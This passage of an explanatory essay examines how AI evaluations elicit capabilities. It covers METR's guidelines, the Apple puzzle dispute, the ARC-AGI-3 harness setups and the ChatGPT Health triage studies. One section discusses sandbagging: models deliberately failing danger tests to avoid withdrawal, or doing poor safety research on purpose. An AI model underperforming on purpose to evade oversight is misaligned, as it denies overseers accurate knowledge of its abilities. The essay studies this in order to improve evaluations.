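The testers first improve the prompts, tools and training using a set of development tasks. They stop when they have dealt with every major cause of failure, or with the five most important if new ones keep appearing. They then run the model on separate test tasks, where they may fix spurious failures but not tune the system to overcome real ones. Without this separation, they could build a scaffold that works on the scored tasks and little else. A much higher score on the development tasks than on the test tasks suggests that the scaffold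 fits the development tasks too closely.

METR also recommends running the whole procedure on a reference model, such as GPT-4, to check that the score is roughly what people who know the model would expect. This serves as a positive control, like a treatment of known effect in a drug trial. METR suggests, but does not require, a password-locked model as a further check.

METR called these recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It had not yet run a full evaluation this way, or confirmed by experiment that the three types of failure behave as described. The auditing game offers a little evidence on the second point. The small Llama model gained the same 10 points on reasoning problems whether its single demonstration came from those problems or from a programming benchmark. This fits METR's description of a fix for a spurious failure, which carries over between tasks,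 but the result comes from only one small model.

METR has continued to distinguish genuine failures from spurious ones in its later work. When it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming, it read many of the failed runs of an earlier version and found both kinds. METR mainly measured the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Leaving out seven faulty tasks raised the estimate from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes, well within the original margin of error. GPT-5's estimate rose by the same proportion, so the faults had made both models look weaker without changing the comparison between them.

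METR described this correction as "highly biased" because it had investigated only failures. A faulty task that let the model succeed undeservedly would have gone uncorrected. The 2024 guidelines allow testers to correct undeserved successes, but to prevent abuse they require a clear bug or evidence that the task has become much easier for people. That caution suits a test for danger, where underestimating the model's abilities is the worse error. Someone who assessed a product this way would correct its undeserved failures but keep most of its undeserved successes, so its score would be too high.

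The AI Security Institute now has its own checklist, which includes running pilot studies and reporting failed elicitation attempts as well as successful ones. The institute calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and says that current methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks. It also reads transcripts because a pass rate alone can't show whether more engineering would let the model solve more tasks, as *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* explains.

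All this takes a lot of work. METR's *autonomy evals guide* estimates that the 2024 procedure takes a small, experienced team up to a month. The sorting matters more as models improve, because when a model passes almost everything, broken tasks are likely to make up more of the remaining failures. According to METR's *february 2026 progress report* (2026), the leading models had nearly exhausted even METR's expanded set of tasks.

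### What planted abilities cannot show

Experiments with locked models give a value of s for an ability that researchers hid. Using that value for a new model assumes that an ability nobody has found is about as easy to recover as one that researchers hid, and there are reasons to doubt this.

An undiscovered ability could be harder to recover than a password-locked one. A password lock can be a simple rule inside the model, whereas a natural failure may depend on the context in more complicated ways. Greenblatt and colleagues had also trained their models to do the hidden task well, which may have made the ability easier to recover. On two of their four tasks, even training on a few of the weak model's bad answers raised the score slightly, which suggests some of the locks were fragile. In a toy experiment with very small models, those locked from the start of training took two to four times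 as much data to unlock as those locked afterwards.

Recovering an ability could also be easier in an ordinary model than in a locked one. Researchers can build a lock to resist elicitation, and this worked to some extent for the harder models in *The Elicitation Game*. A model that fails because it answers in the wrong format has no such resistance built in.

Greenblatt and colleagues say that their results are less informative about ordinary elicitation failures than about intentional sandbagging. This limits how useful the results are in disputes over failure studies, which usually concern ordinary elicitation failures. The fact that one demonstration unlocked a password-locked model does not show that a chatbot would have passed a test it failed. The high recovery rates are also not enough to show that a model is harmless, because the experiments do not measure what new tools, scaffolds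 or extensive further training would add.

### Whether sandbagging breaks the parallel

Sandbagging could make a failed test of a dangerous ability weaker evidence of inability than a failed test of useful work. A model that tends to protect its own continued use has a reason to fail a test that could get it withdrawn, but no obvious reason to fail at finding bugs for a customer.

*Propensities Please* (2026) set up such a situation with questions about data analysis. The researchers gave the model only the task in one condition, and in the other they added a note saying that high-scoring models would have the relevant ability removed. The note would give a model that tends to protect its abilities an incentive to score lower. Because the set-up is contrived, even a clear difference between the conditions would not show how often models sandbag in ordinary tests.

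METR found no evidence of sandbagging in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's written reasoning, and thought it unlikely that the model could seriously mislead testers without leaving traces. But METR described its evidence as weak and relied partly on unverified assurances from OpenAI, including one that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant abilities. Taylor and colleagues warn that a developer can also suppress abilities by accident, because a shallow method of removing dangerous knowledge may only hide it. This would again affect tests for dangerous abilities more than tests of useful work.

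These possibilities lower s for some danger tests, but the rule for interpreting a failure stays the same. Suppose a method reveals an ability nine times in ten when the model tries. If there is a one in five chance that a capable model would underperform in a way the method can't overcome, s falls from 0.9 to 0.72. A reader who was 50 percent confident that the model had the ability should be 22 percent confident after a failed test, instead of 9 percent. Someone who trusts a failed danger test less for this reason is not applying a double standard, provided they can explain why the model might sandbag and why the testers' methods would not have overcome it.

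Models may also have a motive to fail outside danger tests. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a model with bad aims might deliberately do poor safety research or overlook faults when checking another copy's work. A developer who concluded from these failures that the model was bad at such work would underestimate a useful ability.

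## Benchmark failures that were rerun with more effort

In the usual dispute over underelicitation, one group reports that a model failed and another repeats the test under different conditions. Reruns of published failures are closer to this than experiments with locked models, which measure how well testers recover an ability that someone hid.

BIG-Bench Hard, an early case, is a set of 23 tasks that Suzgun and colleagues collected in 2022 from a larger benchmark because language models had scored below the average human rater on them. The standard prompt included a few example questions with only their answers. Suzgun's group added step-by-step reasoning before each answer (chain-of-thought prompting) and did no further training. Google's PaLM then beat the average rater on 10 of the tasks and OpenAI's Codex on 17, leaving six on which Codex still fell short. One task, Web of Lies, describes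 a chain of people who accuse or vouch for each other and asks whether the last one is telling the truth. PaLM models of every size had scored about 50 percent on it, the same as guessing. With the new prompt, scores rose with model size from about 45 percent to nearly 100.

### Apple's puzzles

The best-documented dispute of this kind began in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. It reported that "reasoning" models, which write out long working before they answer, failed to solve puzzles beyond a certain size. The researchers mainly compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 with counterparts that answer directly, and also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. They chose puzzles because they could raise the difficulty in small steps, and because models may have memorised answers to the usual mathematics benchmarks.

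| Puzzle | Task | Approximate point of collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of disks to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 7 or 8 disks (127 or 255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Swap two rows of checkers that can only slide or jump forwards | 4 checkers of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Ferry actors and their agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 3 pairs (11 moves) |
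| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given order | Up to 30 blocks, depending on the model |

Each model had 25 tries at each puzzle size, no tools, and up to 64,000 tokens (word fragments). An answer counted only if every move was legal and the last one reached the goal. Accuracy fell to nearly zero past the collapse point. Around there, the models also began to write less working, though they were well below the token limit. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping hardly helped. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current methods may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

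### Which objections were right

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) was the most widely shared reply. Lawsen credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing and, according to the news site The Decoder, later said the paper was a joke full of errors. Some of the paper's objections were still correct.

One objection concerned River Crossing. Apple's team had used a three-seat boat for all the larger puzzles, which made those with six or more pairs unsolvable, and the models had lost marks for not solving them. Apple dropped those cases in its revised paper, but noted that most models had already collapsed at three pairs, where a solution exists, so the objection explains only some of the failures.

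The objection about output limits was right only for the largest towers. A tower of n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, and Lawsen allows 10 tokens per move. Twelve disks then need about 41,000 tokens, which fits Apple's budget, but thirteen need about 82,000, which doesn't. Apple has since removed everything above twelve disks. But eight disks need only about 2,600 tokens, so Marcus argued in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper* that the limit cannot explain the overall pattern. Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before the limit. In an earlier draft, Lawsen had put the limit at six or seven disks, mistakenly assuming that the models rewrote the whole list of moves at every step. Apple's team adds that the first wrong move on ten-disk puzzles typically came around move 100 of 1,023.

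Lawrence Chan of METR found another explanation by rerunning the test and reading the answers. *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* (Chan, 2025) reports that, with nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the full list of moves would take too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm, and then printed a wrong list without working through it. This explains the drop in the amount of reasoning text better than a limit on reasoning ability does. Under the conditional account of ability described earlier, a model's failure on a task it didn't work through doesn't show that it can't do the task. But Chan reports this behaviour only from nine disks, and accuracy was already falling at seven and eight.

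Lawsen also changed the task, asking several models for a short program that prints the 15-disk solution. In a small number of trials, nearly all the programs worked, and each took under 5,000 tokens, compared with about 330,000 for the full list of moves. Chan argues that a model that can write and explain the program understands the puzzle. *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) calls the collapse an "agentic gap", produced by testing models without the means to act. Shojaee and colleagues answer that programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so a correct one may show only recall. Marcus makes the same point with a mathematics exam, where software could do the integration but the teacher wants to know whether the student can.

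Both sides have a reasonable argument because they are defending different claims. The program is useful to someone who needs the puzzle solved, but it is little evidence of whether the model can keep track of a long procedure. Chan criticizes Apple's paper, but he also found some evidence for the worry about recall. The models did much better on River Crossing with three pairs when he used its familiar names, "jealous husbands" or "missionaries and cannibals", and they sometimes gave the right answer even though their working had not reached it.

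A smaller objection concerns the Blocks World prompt that Lawsen quotes, which asked for the minimum number of moves. A minimal solution can be far harder to find than just a valid one, although Apple's checker accepted any valid solution. The objection led to no published rescoring. The prompt in the revised paper no longer asks for the minimum.

### Later reruns of the puzzles

*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the Tower of Hanoi test with a limit of 30,000 tokens. No answer reached the limit, and the paper concludes that token limits were not the main cause of failure.

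In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time instead of a full solution, starting each request from the position it had reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse. They began to struggle at four disks and often made legal moves back and forth without solving the puzzle.

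On River Crossing, the same team tested only solvable puzzles, and Gemini solved one with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat. With four seats, extra pairs add repetition but no planning, because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across a pair at a time. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with three seats. Gemini also had little trouble with two-seat boats, where the models Apple tested had failed at three pairs. The team reused Apple's prompts almost unchanged, so that improvement probably came from the newer model and not from better elicitation.

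*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) offers an explanation of the collapse. It reports a test that asked models for the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle, with the disks numbered in random order so that a memorised solution would not help. Accuracy again collapsed as the number of moves grew, and the curve fitted a build-up of small random errors. Such errors can make the fall look sudden even when accuracy on each move stays the same. A model that gets each move right 99 percent of the time, independently, will complete 31 moves about 73 percent of the time, 127 moves 28 percent of the time, 255 moves 8 percent of the time, and 1,023 moves almost never.

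Apple's team had tested whether unlucky word choices caused the failures by removing the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's choice of words. The model then solved none of the eight-disk puzzles, compared with 18 percent when the randomness was left in. This shows that unlucky word choices were not the main cause, but errors could still have built up, because a model can make mistakes without any randomness.

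If small slips are the problem, checking every move should help. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* and solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't write out long reasoning before answering. Each request contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asked for the next move and the resulting position. The software repeated each request until one answer had come up three more times than any other, and it discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format.

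If each answer is right with probability p and, in the worst case, all the wrong answers agree, then the first answer to lead by k votes is right with probability 1/(1 + ((1−p)/p)^k). With an error rate of one in 1,000 and a lead of three votes, about one step in a billion goes wrong, so a million steps will very probably succeed. The calculation assumes that errors are independent. When the model ran the same 10,000 steps twice, no step went wrong in both runs.

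Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy to test execution separately from insight, and they chose the one that models most often suggest on their own. Their experiment therefore did not test whether the model could plan a solution to an unfamiliar puzzle. It showed that a weak model inside a good scaffold can carry out a procedure thousands of times longer than the ones on which stronger models had failed.

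The narrow version of Apple's finding has held up. Models of early 2025, working alone and in one attempt, could not reliably write out a few hundred moves that each depended on the last. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar collapses across nine kinds of puzzle. Newer models have a higher limit, and tools raise it further. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), two leading models worked through logic circuits of increasing depth. Without tools, one solved all 10 of the shallowest circuits and the other solved 6 of 10. On much deeper circuits, accuracy was 1 percent without tools and 88 percent when a model could run code. Apple's results on four puzzles never supported the wider conclusion about reasoning in general, as Apple partly acknowledges in its section on limitations.

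### Two setups for ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games from the nonprofit ARC Prize. Players receive no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal by acting. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people take.

After GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI examined the test harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used "compaction", which summarises old messages instead of dropping them. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model produced a sixth as much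 output. That fits METR's description of a spurious failure. But OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48 percent, so the model still fell short, though by less than it had first appeared.

ARC Prize responded that a standard setup without any company's special features keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. It then tested OpenAI's next model both ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on games that the public cannot see:

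| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100 percent in November 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. The same page lists GPT-6 at 99.95 percent, which is close to its best score with the adapted setup and far above its score with the standard one, so the 100 percent probably comes from the adapted setup too.

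ARC Prize defends the standard setup by arguing that it gives every model the same minimal interface and all the information it needs, and lets the model decide which notes to keep. ARC Prize thinks a truly general intelligence should be able to cope with that. The adapted setup instead measures how well the model does with the memory features its developer built for it. ARC Prize now reports both.

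The argument for adapted setups is that they match how people use the models. OpenAI trains its models to rely on earlier reasoning and keeps that reasoning in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool. Using the same minimal interface for every model can also handicap some more than others. This could explain an odd result in the table, where GPT-6 Astra did better under the standard setup with no private reasoning than with a little. Without private reasoning, it may have put more of its thinking into the notes that were kept. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize ran these tests itself.

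The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, implies that the higher score was a kind of over-elicitation, but the standard setup is also a harness, and the adapted one gave the model no information about the games. A third setup let Astra write and run its own code, which it used to build maze solvers and planners. ARC Prize credits those results to the model and its tools together, because its human testers had no such tools.

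Harness vendors have reported even larger jumps. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Claude Opus 5's score of 99.95 percent in the company's own software with its official score of 30.16 percent. The comparison is fair only if both scores come from the same games.

The adapted score is better evidence of what GPT-6 Astra can do, while the standard score is better for ranking models under equal conditions. The same would be true if the games had tested a dangerous skill, and a developer who reported only the standard score at low effort would have described a model that can do almost every task as one that usually fails.

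### What the gains are worth in training compute

Researchers sometimes express the value of elicitation as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute it would have taken to raise the score by the same amount. For example, if a new prompt raises a score from 40 to 50 percent, and reaching 50 percent without it would have taken ten times the training compute, the gain is tenfold.

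Davidson and colleagues introduced this measure in December 2023 in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Using published results rather than new experiments, they estimated that most of the techniques they surveyed improved performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and some as much as a more than twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent of what the original training did. The AI Security Institute gives a similar range of five to twenty times in its undated account of elicitation.

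These figures come from particular techniques on particular benchmarks, so a factor of ten can't be added to just any failed test. The measure also doesn't work in some of the most striking cases. With the original prompt, PaLM scored at chance on Web of Lies at every size tested, so no amount of extra training compute within that range would have matched the improvement from changing the prompt.

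### When the tester's help does the work

A rerun can also overstate a model's ability if the extra effort supplies the answer. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, has raised this objection for years. His team studies planning. In *LLMs don’t do formal reasoning*, Marcus cites the team's finding that OpenAI's o1 performed much worse as problems grew.

Kambhampati's essay *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) compares prompting a model until its plan is correct to questioning Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was watching the questioner, who unknowingly relaxed slightly at the right number. Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer. Kambhampati argues that the credit for the final plan belongs to the person prompting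 the model, because the model guesses and the person knows which guesses are wrong.

The effect can be large. A model that guesses at random on questions with four options scores 25 percent. If a tester with the answer key asks "are you sure?" after each wrong answer, and the model then picks an option it hasn't tried, the score rises to 50 percent after one hint and 100 percent after three.

Choosing a prompt by its score on the test questions leaks answers in a less obvious way. If a tester tries 20 useless prompts on 50 true-or-false questions and the model guesses every time, the best prompt will score about 63 percent on average, but only 50 percent on new questions. For this reason, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says that the organisation reports top scores only on hidden tasks. ARC Prize also noted that one entrant in its 2026 contest found results on the public games to be a poor guide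 to the official ranking.

Worked examples can also give away the method. In *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (2024), Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati found that step-by-step examples helped models solve block-stacking problems mainly when the examples closely matched the problem, and that the benefit faded as the stacks grew taller than those in the examples. The models had apparently followed a pattern without learning the general procedure.

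The best reply to Kambhampati is that selection can add only a limited amount of information. Choosing one answer out of 20 supplies at most about 4.3 bits (log₂ 20), which is enough to settle a true-or-false question but far too little to specify a 255-move solution. Someone guessing between just two moves at each step would have practically no chance of producing that solution in 20 attempts. If one of a model's 20 attempts at such a solution is correct, most of the information in it came from the model, and the person only recognised that it was correct.

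Software can also replace the person's contribution. Kambhampati himself proposes pairing models with programs that check their plans, and a programmer's automatic tests do the same job. The checker's help is legitimate when it is part of the system people will use, although the credit belongs to the whole system. Meyerson's voting needs even less outside help, because it relies on agreement among the model's answers and doesn't use the correct answer.

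Under Firestone's rule, help is legitimate if it removes an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested, and a leak if it supplies that ability. Testers can usually tell the two apart by asking whether the help would change if the answer changed, and by choosing the help before they try it on new questions.

| Help | Claim it can support | Claim it cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| A general instruction to reason step by step | The model can answer such questions when prompted this way | Users who ask bare questions will get the same results |
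| Keeping the model's earlier reasoning | The model can learn unfamiliar games | It can do so under the standard interface |
| Supplying the Tower of Hanoi strategy | The system can carry out a long procedure | The model can devise the procedure |
| A familiar name for a puzzle | The model can produce a known solution | It can solve new puzzles of that kind |
| A person with the answer key who asks for another try | Hardly any claim about the model, if the options are few | The model can find the answer unaided |

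The same help can therefore correct a flaw in the test of one claim but give away the answer in the test of another. A critic who reruns a failed test, whether on puzzles, medical advice or malware, has to say which claim the new score is evidence about.

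## The dispute over ChatGPT Health and emergency triage

In February 2026, researchers at the Mount Sinai health system in New York reported that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health chatbot, gave insufficiently urgent advice in about half of its responses to medical emergencies. OpenAI replied that the test did not resemble how people use the product. A group in Australia then varied the test's format to see how much it affected the result, and later withdrew part of its initial conclusion.

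On January 7, OpenAI had launched ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT where people can connect their medical records and ask about their health. The company said it did not intend the product for diagnosis or treatment. But according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health*, doctors had helped shape "how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician", which is close to what the Mount Sinai group tested. Triage is the decision about how soon a patient needs care. Under-triage means recommending less urgent care than the patient needs, and over-triage means recommending more.

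### The Mount Sinai test

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) published the study in *Nature Medicine* as *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 30 clinical scenarios in two versions each, one giving only symptoms and medical history and the other adding measurements such as laboratory results. They presented each of the 60 cases in 16 ways, varying the patient's race and gender, whether friends or family had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced barriers to getting care. They collected the resulting 960 responses between January 9 and 11, each in a new conversation on the ChatGPT website.

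Three doctors had used medical guidelines to assign each case one of four levels:

- A: monitor at home
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks
- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- D: go to the emergency room now

For half of the cases, they accepted either of two neighbouring levels.

The prompt set out the patient's details under headings and told the chatbot to use only the information in the message. The chatbot had to give an explanation of up to 150 words, one letter from A to D, and a confidence percentage. The last line told it to choose a letter even if it would normally ask clarifying questions.

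In the emergencies where D was the only accepted answer, ChatGPT Health chose C in 33 of 64 responses (51.6 percent). It also recommended seeing a doctor in 65 percent of responses to cases that called for home care. It was more accurate at the intermediate levels, with 93 percent accuracy at level B and 77 percent at level C.

### OpenAI's reply and the argument from tidy inputs

An OpenAI spokesperson welcomed the research but said the company had built ChatGPT Health for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions (Medical Economics, 2026, *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test*). In another statement, to Healthcare Brew (2026), OpenAI called the study "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". This is the defence set out earlier, that a failure study used the wrong method. It is unusually fair here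 because ordinary users get free-text answers and follow-up questions without any skill or special prompt, so a retest that restored them would not be over-elicitation.

The Mount Sinai paper already addressed this objection by arguing that if the chatbot under-triages half of emergencies when given clear, complete information, its performance with incomplete information "is unlikely to be superior". The paper's cases were complete, organised and clearly written, whereas real patients leave things out.

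That argument assumes that a real conversation differs from the test only by containing less information. But the chatbot can also ask for what is missing, so its advice could be better or worse than in the test. The group's own results for emergencies also fit the argument poorly. ChatGPT Health sent a patient with a dangerous complication of diabetes to the emergency room in all 16 variants that gave only symptoms, but in only 11 of the 16 that added laboratory results. Across all the cases with one accepted answer, though, adding measurements raised accuracy from 55 to 78 percent.

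A reviewer raised the format problem before publication, according to the journal's published review file. The reviewer doubted that real patients would write such prompts and suggested letting the model answer freely, then sorting its answers into the four levels. Ramaswamy and colleagues kept the required letter because it made scoring reproducible. They confirmed that they had tried no other wording and added a limitation that free answers might have contained more hedged advice. They told the reviewers that only a direct test with realistic messages could show whether real use would be better or worse, which is more cautious than the sentence in the paper.

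### Four cases behind the headline

The 64 emergency responses came from only two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (dangerously acidic blood caused by a lack of insulin). Each scenario had two versions, and each of these four cases had 16 variants. The asthma patient accounted for 28 of the 33 errors.

A reviewer objected that the variants had barely affected the chatbot's answers overall, so the researchers had not really tested it 960 times. The headline error rate of 51.6 percent came from 64 responses to four cases. If those responses were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 39 to 64 percent. But the error rates in the four cases were 81, 94, 31 and 0 percent, and if the cases are treated as a sample of four, the interval runs from 0 to 100 percent. The figure therefore describes how ChatGPT Health handled these four cases, and is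 not a usable estimate for emergencies in general.

During the review, the group added four textbook emergencies: stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health chose D, the emergency room, in all 128 responses. These cases serve as a positive control because they show that the chatbot could choose correctly under the same restrictions when the danger was obvious. Including them would lower the error rate to 33 in 192, or 17 percent. Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, told Michigan Public in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) that the chatbot had trouble with cases involving an "element of time".

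One such case was the asthma patient, who had been wheezing for 12 hours and had used an inhaler four times with partial relief, but could still speak in full sentences. In the version with measurements, a raised carbon dioxide level and weak breathing pointed to approaching respiratory failure. The other version left out those measurements, but D was still the only accepted answer.

In the examples that the group published, ChatGPT Health's written explanation to the asthma patient described the attack as not looking immediately life-threatening but needing prompt attention. It had not recommended the emergency room in prose and then picked a letter that contradicted this advice.

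### The first replication

David Fraile Navarro and two colleagues at Macquarie University in Sydney could not test ChatGPT Health because it was not available in their region. In March 2026 they instead tested GPT-5.2, two Claude models and two Gemini models through APIs. Their paper is titled *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera, 2026).

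They tested five models on 17 cases of their own, which language models had written under a doctor's direction. The models chose the right triage level 63.6 percent of the time with the Mount Sinai format, and 70.1 percent of the time when the messages were in a patient's style and the answers were free text. Two language models sorted the free-text answers into the four levels. All five models tested recognised diabetic ketoacidosis as an emergency every time.

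The most striking result came from an asthma case that the researchers presented 25 times with a required letter and 25 times without, keeping the clinical details the same.

| Model | Chose emergency care with a required letter | Recommended emergency care in free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
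| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

A test that required a letter would therefore have shown three models almost completely failing to give advice that they gave reliably in prose. The effect also depended on how the case was worded. When the researchers kept the required letter but rewrote the case in everyday language, GPT-5.2 improved from 0 of 5 to 4 of 5, while Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 5 of 5 to 0 of 5.

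A smaller check in the same study is more directly relevant to ChatGPT Health. The researchers gave GPT-5.2 all 16 variants of the original Mount Sinai prompts for the symptom-only asthma and ketoacidosis cases, including the required letter answer and the ban on questions. It chose the emergency room all 32 times. ChatGPT Health had failed on 15 of the same 16 asthma prompts. Since another model passed under the same format, the format alone can't explain those failures. Something about ChatGPT Health or its underlying model, which the Mount Sinai group logged as a "mini" version of GPT-5, must have contributed.

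The March study also offered some evidence that free text may not always help. The researchers twice ran one of the original asthma prompts without its answer format, and both times GPT-5.2 switched from recommending the emergency room to recommending the next less urgent level of care.

### The original cases and the reversal

Fraile Navarro and colleagues later ran all 60 original cases on six models, using the variant of each with no reassuring relative and no obstacle to care. They also rewrote each case as a message that a patient might send, keeping every fact, and a doctor checked the rewrites. This let them vary the wording and the answer format separately.

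| Wording | Answer | Correct level, all 60 cases | Under-triage, four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient-style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

This time the most natural combination, a patient's message with a free-text answer, did worst on both measures. Its overall accuracy was 3.1 points lower than that of the exact original prompt, whereas free text and natural wording had gained 6.4 points in March. Overall accuracy was highest when the model had to answer the patient-style message with a letter.

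The numbers below show where the errors came from by counting the responses to each emergency case that fell short of D. A range means that the two language models that judged the free-text answers disagreed.

| Case | ChatGPT Health, 16 variants | Six models, original prompt | Six models, patient-style, free text | Six models, patient-style, letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, with measurements | 13 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 4–5 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
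| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, with measurements | 5 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 6–9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

The 50 percent error rate in free text is close to the 52 percent in the Mount Sinai study only by coincidence. ChatGPT Health's errors were mostly about asthma, while many of the free-text errors were about a ketoacidosis case that ChatGPT Health had always got right. The 17 percent rate should be compared with 25 percent instead of 52 percent, because ChatGPT Health erred on one of the four cases in the only variant that the six models received.

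### How conditional advice became an error

In free text, the models typically told the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis to check blood sugar and ketones at once, to seek care the same day, and to go to the emergency room if the readings were high or the patient could not take them. The judges were told to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions. They often scored this advice as C, which counts as under-triage. Every free-text answer scored below D received a C.

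The scale is part of the problem because it has no level between "within 24–48 hours" and "now". Advice to see a doctor today fits neither, so a judge has to choose one. Of six answers to the original ketoacidosis wording without the answer format, one judge counted a single answer as recommending emergency care, and the other counted five.

By a rough keyword count, 60 percent of the free-text answers to the patient-style messages made urgent care depend on information missing from the message, and 37 percent asked the patient a question. The test often stopped at what would have been the first answer in a longer conversation. A patient who replies may get the right advice, but the difference between C and D could still matter for one who reads "see someone today" and stops there.

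A doctor on the team also audited a small sample, weighted towards difficult cases, and rated 20 of 23 responses safe. The auditor did not agree that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency room, although Ramaswamy had told NBC News that any doctor would say so. One auditor's opinion is weak evidence against the judgment of three doctors who worked from guidelines and agreed closely with each other. Still, the disagreement concerns the scenario that produced 28 of the 33 errors, and the case for D is weakest in the version without measurements.

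### From "not" to "not only"

The team changed "not model capability" in its title to "not only model capability", and wrote that the new results did not support its earlier claim that natural interaction rescues triage in general. One reason was the reversal, and another was that the models had written a separate response for each format. If a model scores differently when answering with a letter than when answering in prose, the experiment can't show whether its advice changed or the scoring treated the same advice differently. Also, only the free answers went through judges.

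The revised paper still overstates some of its conclusions. It says that a rate that changes so much with the format, while the clinical content stays the same, is a property of the measurement rather than the models. But the team did not hold the advice constant, and the symptom-only asthma case produced mostly C answers in every format.

*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026), by a related team, examines where inside a model the format has its effect. The team ran the patient-style versions of the 60 cases on three smaller models whose internal signals they could read. Free text raised accuracy by 17 percentage points in the smallest, Gemma 3 4B, and lowered it by 10 in Gemma 3 12B and by 7 in Qwen3-8B, though the last difference could easily be chance. In the smallest model, shuffling which letter stood for which option raised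 accuracy from 55 to 70 percent, almost as high as with free text. Much of that model's apparent weakness at triage therefore came from how the options were lettered.

The team could also tell emergencies from other cases almost perfectly from the models' internal signals during processing of the description, whichever answer format followed. These signals were weaker when the models began to answer, and in Qwen they had disappeared. This resembles the evidence that Millière and Rathkopf wanted before anyone calls a failure auxiliary, because it suggests that a model can represent the urgency internally and still choose the wrong letter. The evidence is not conclusive, however, because the signals also weakened before free-text answers, and when the team altered format-related internal features in the smallest model, at most two of its 60 answers changed.

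### What each side could claim

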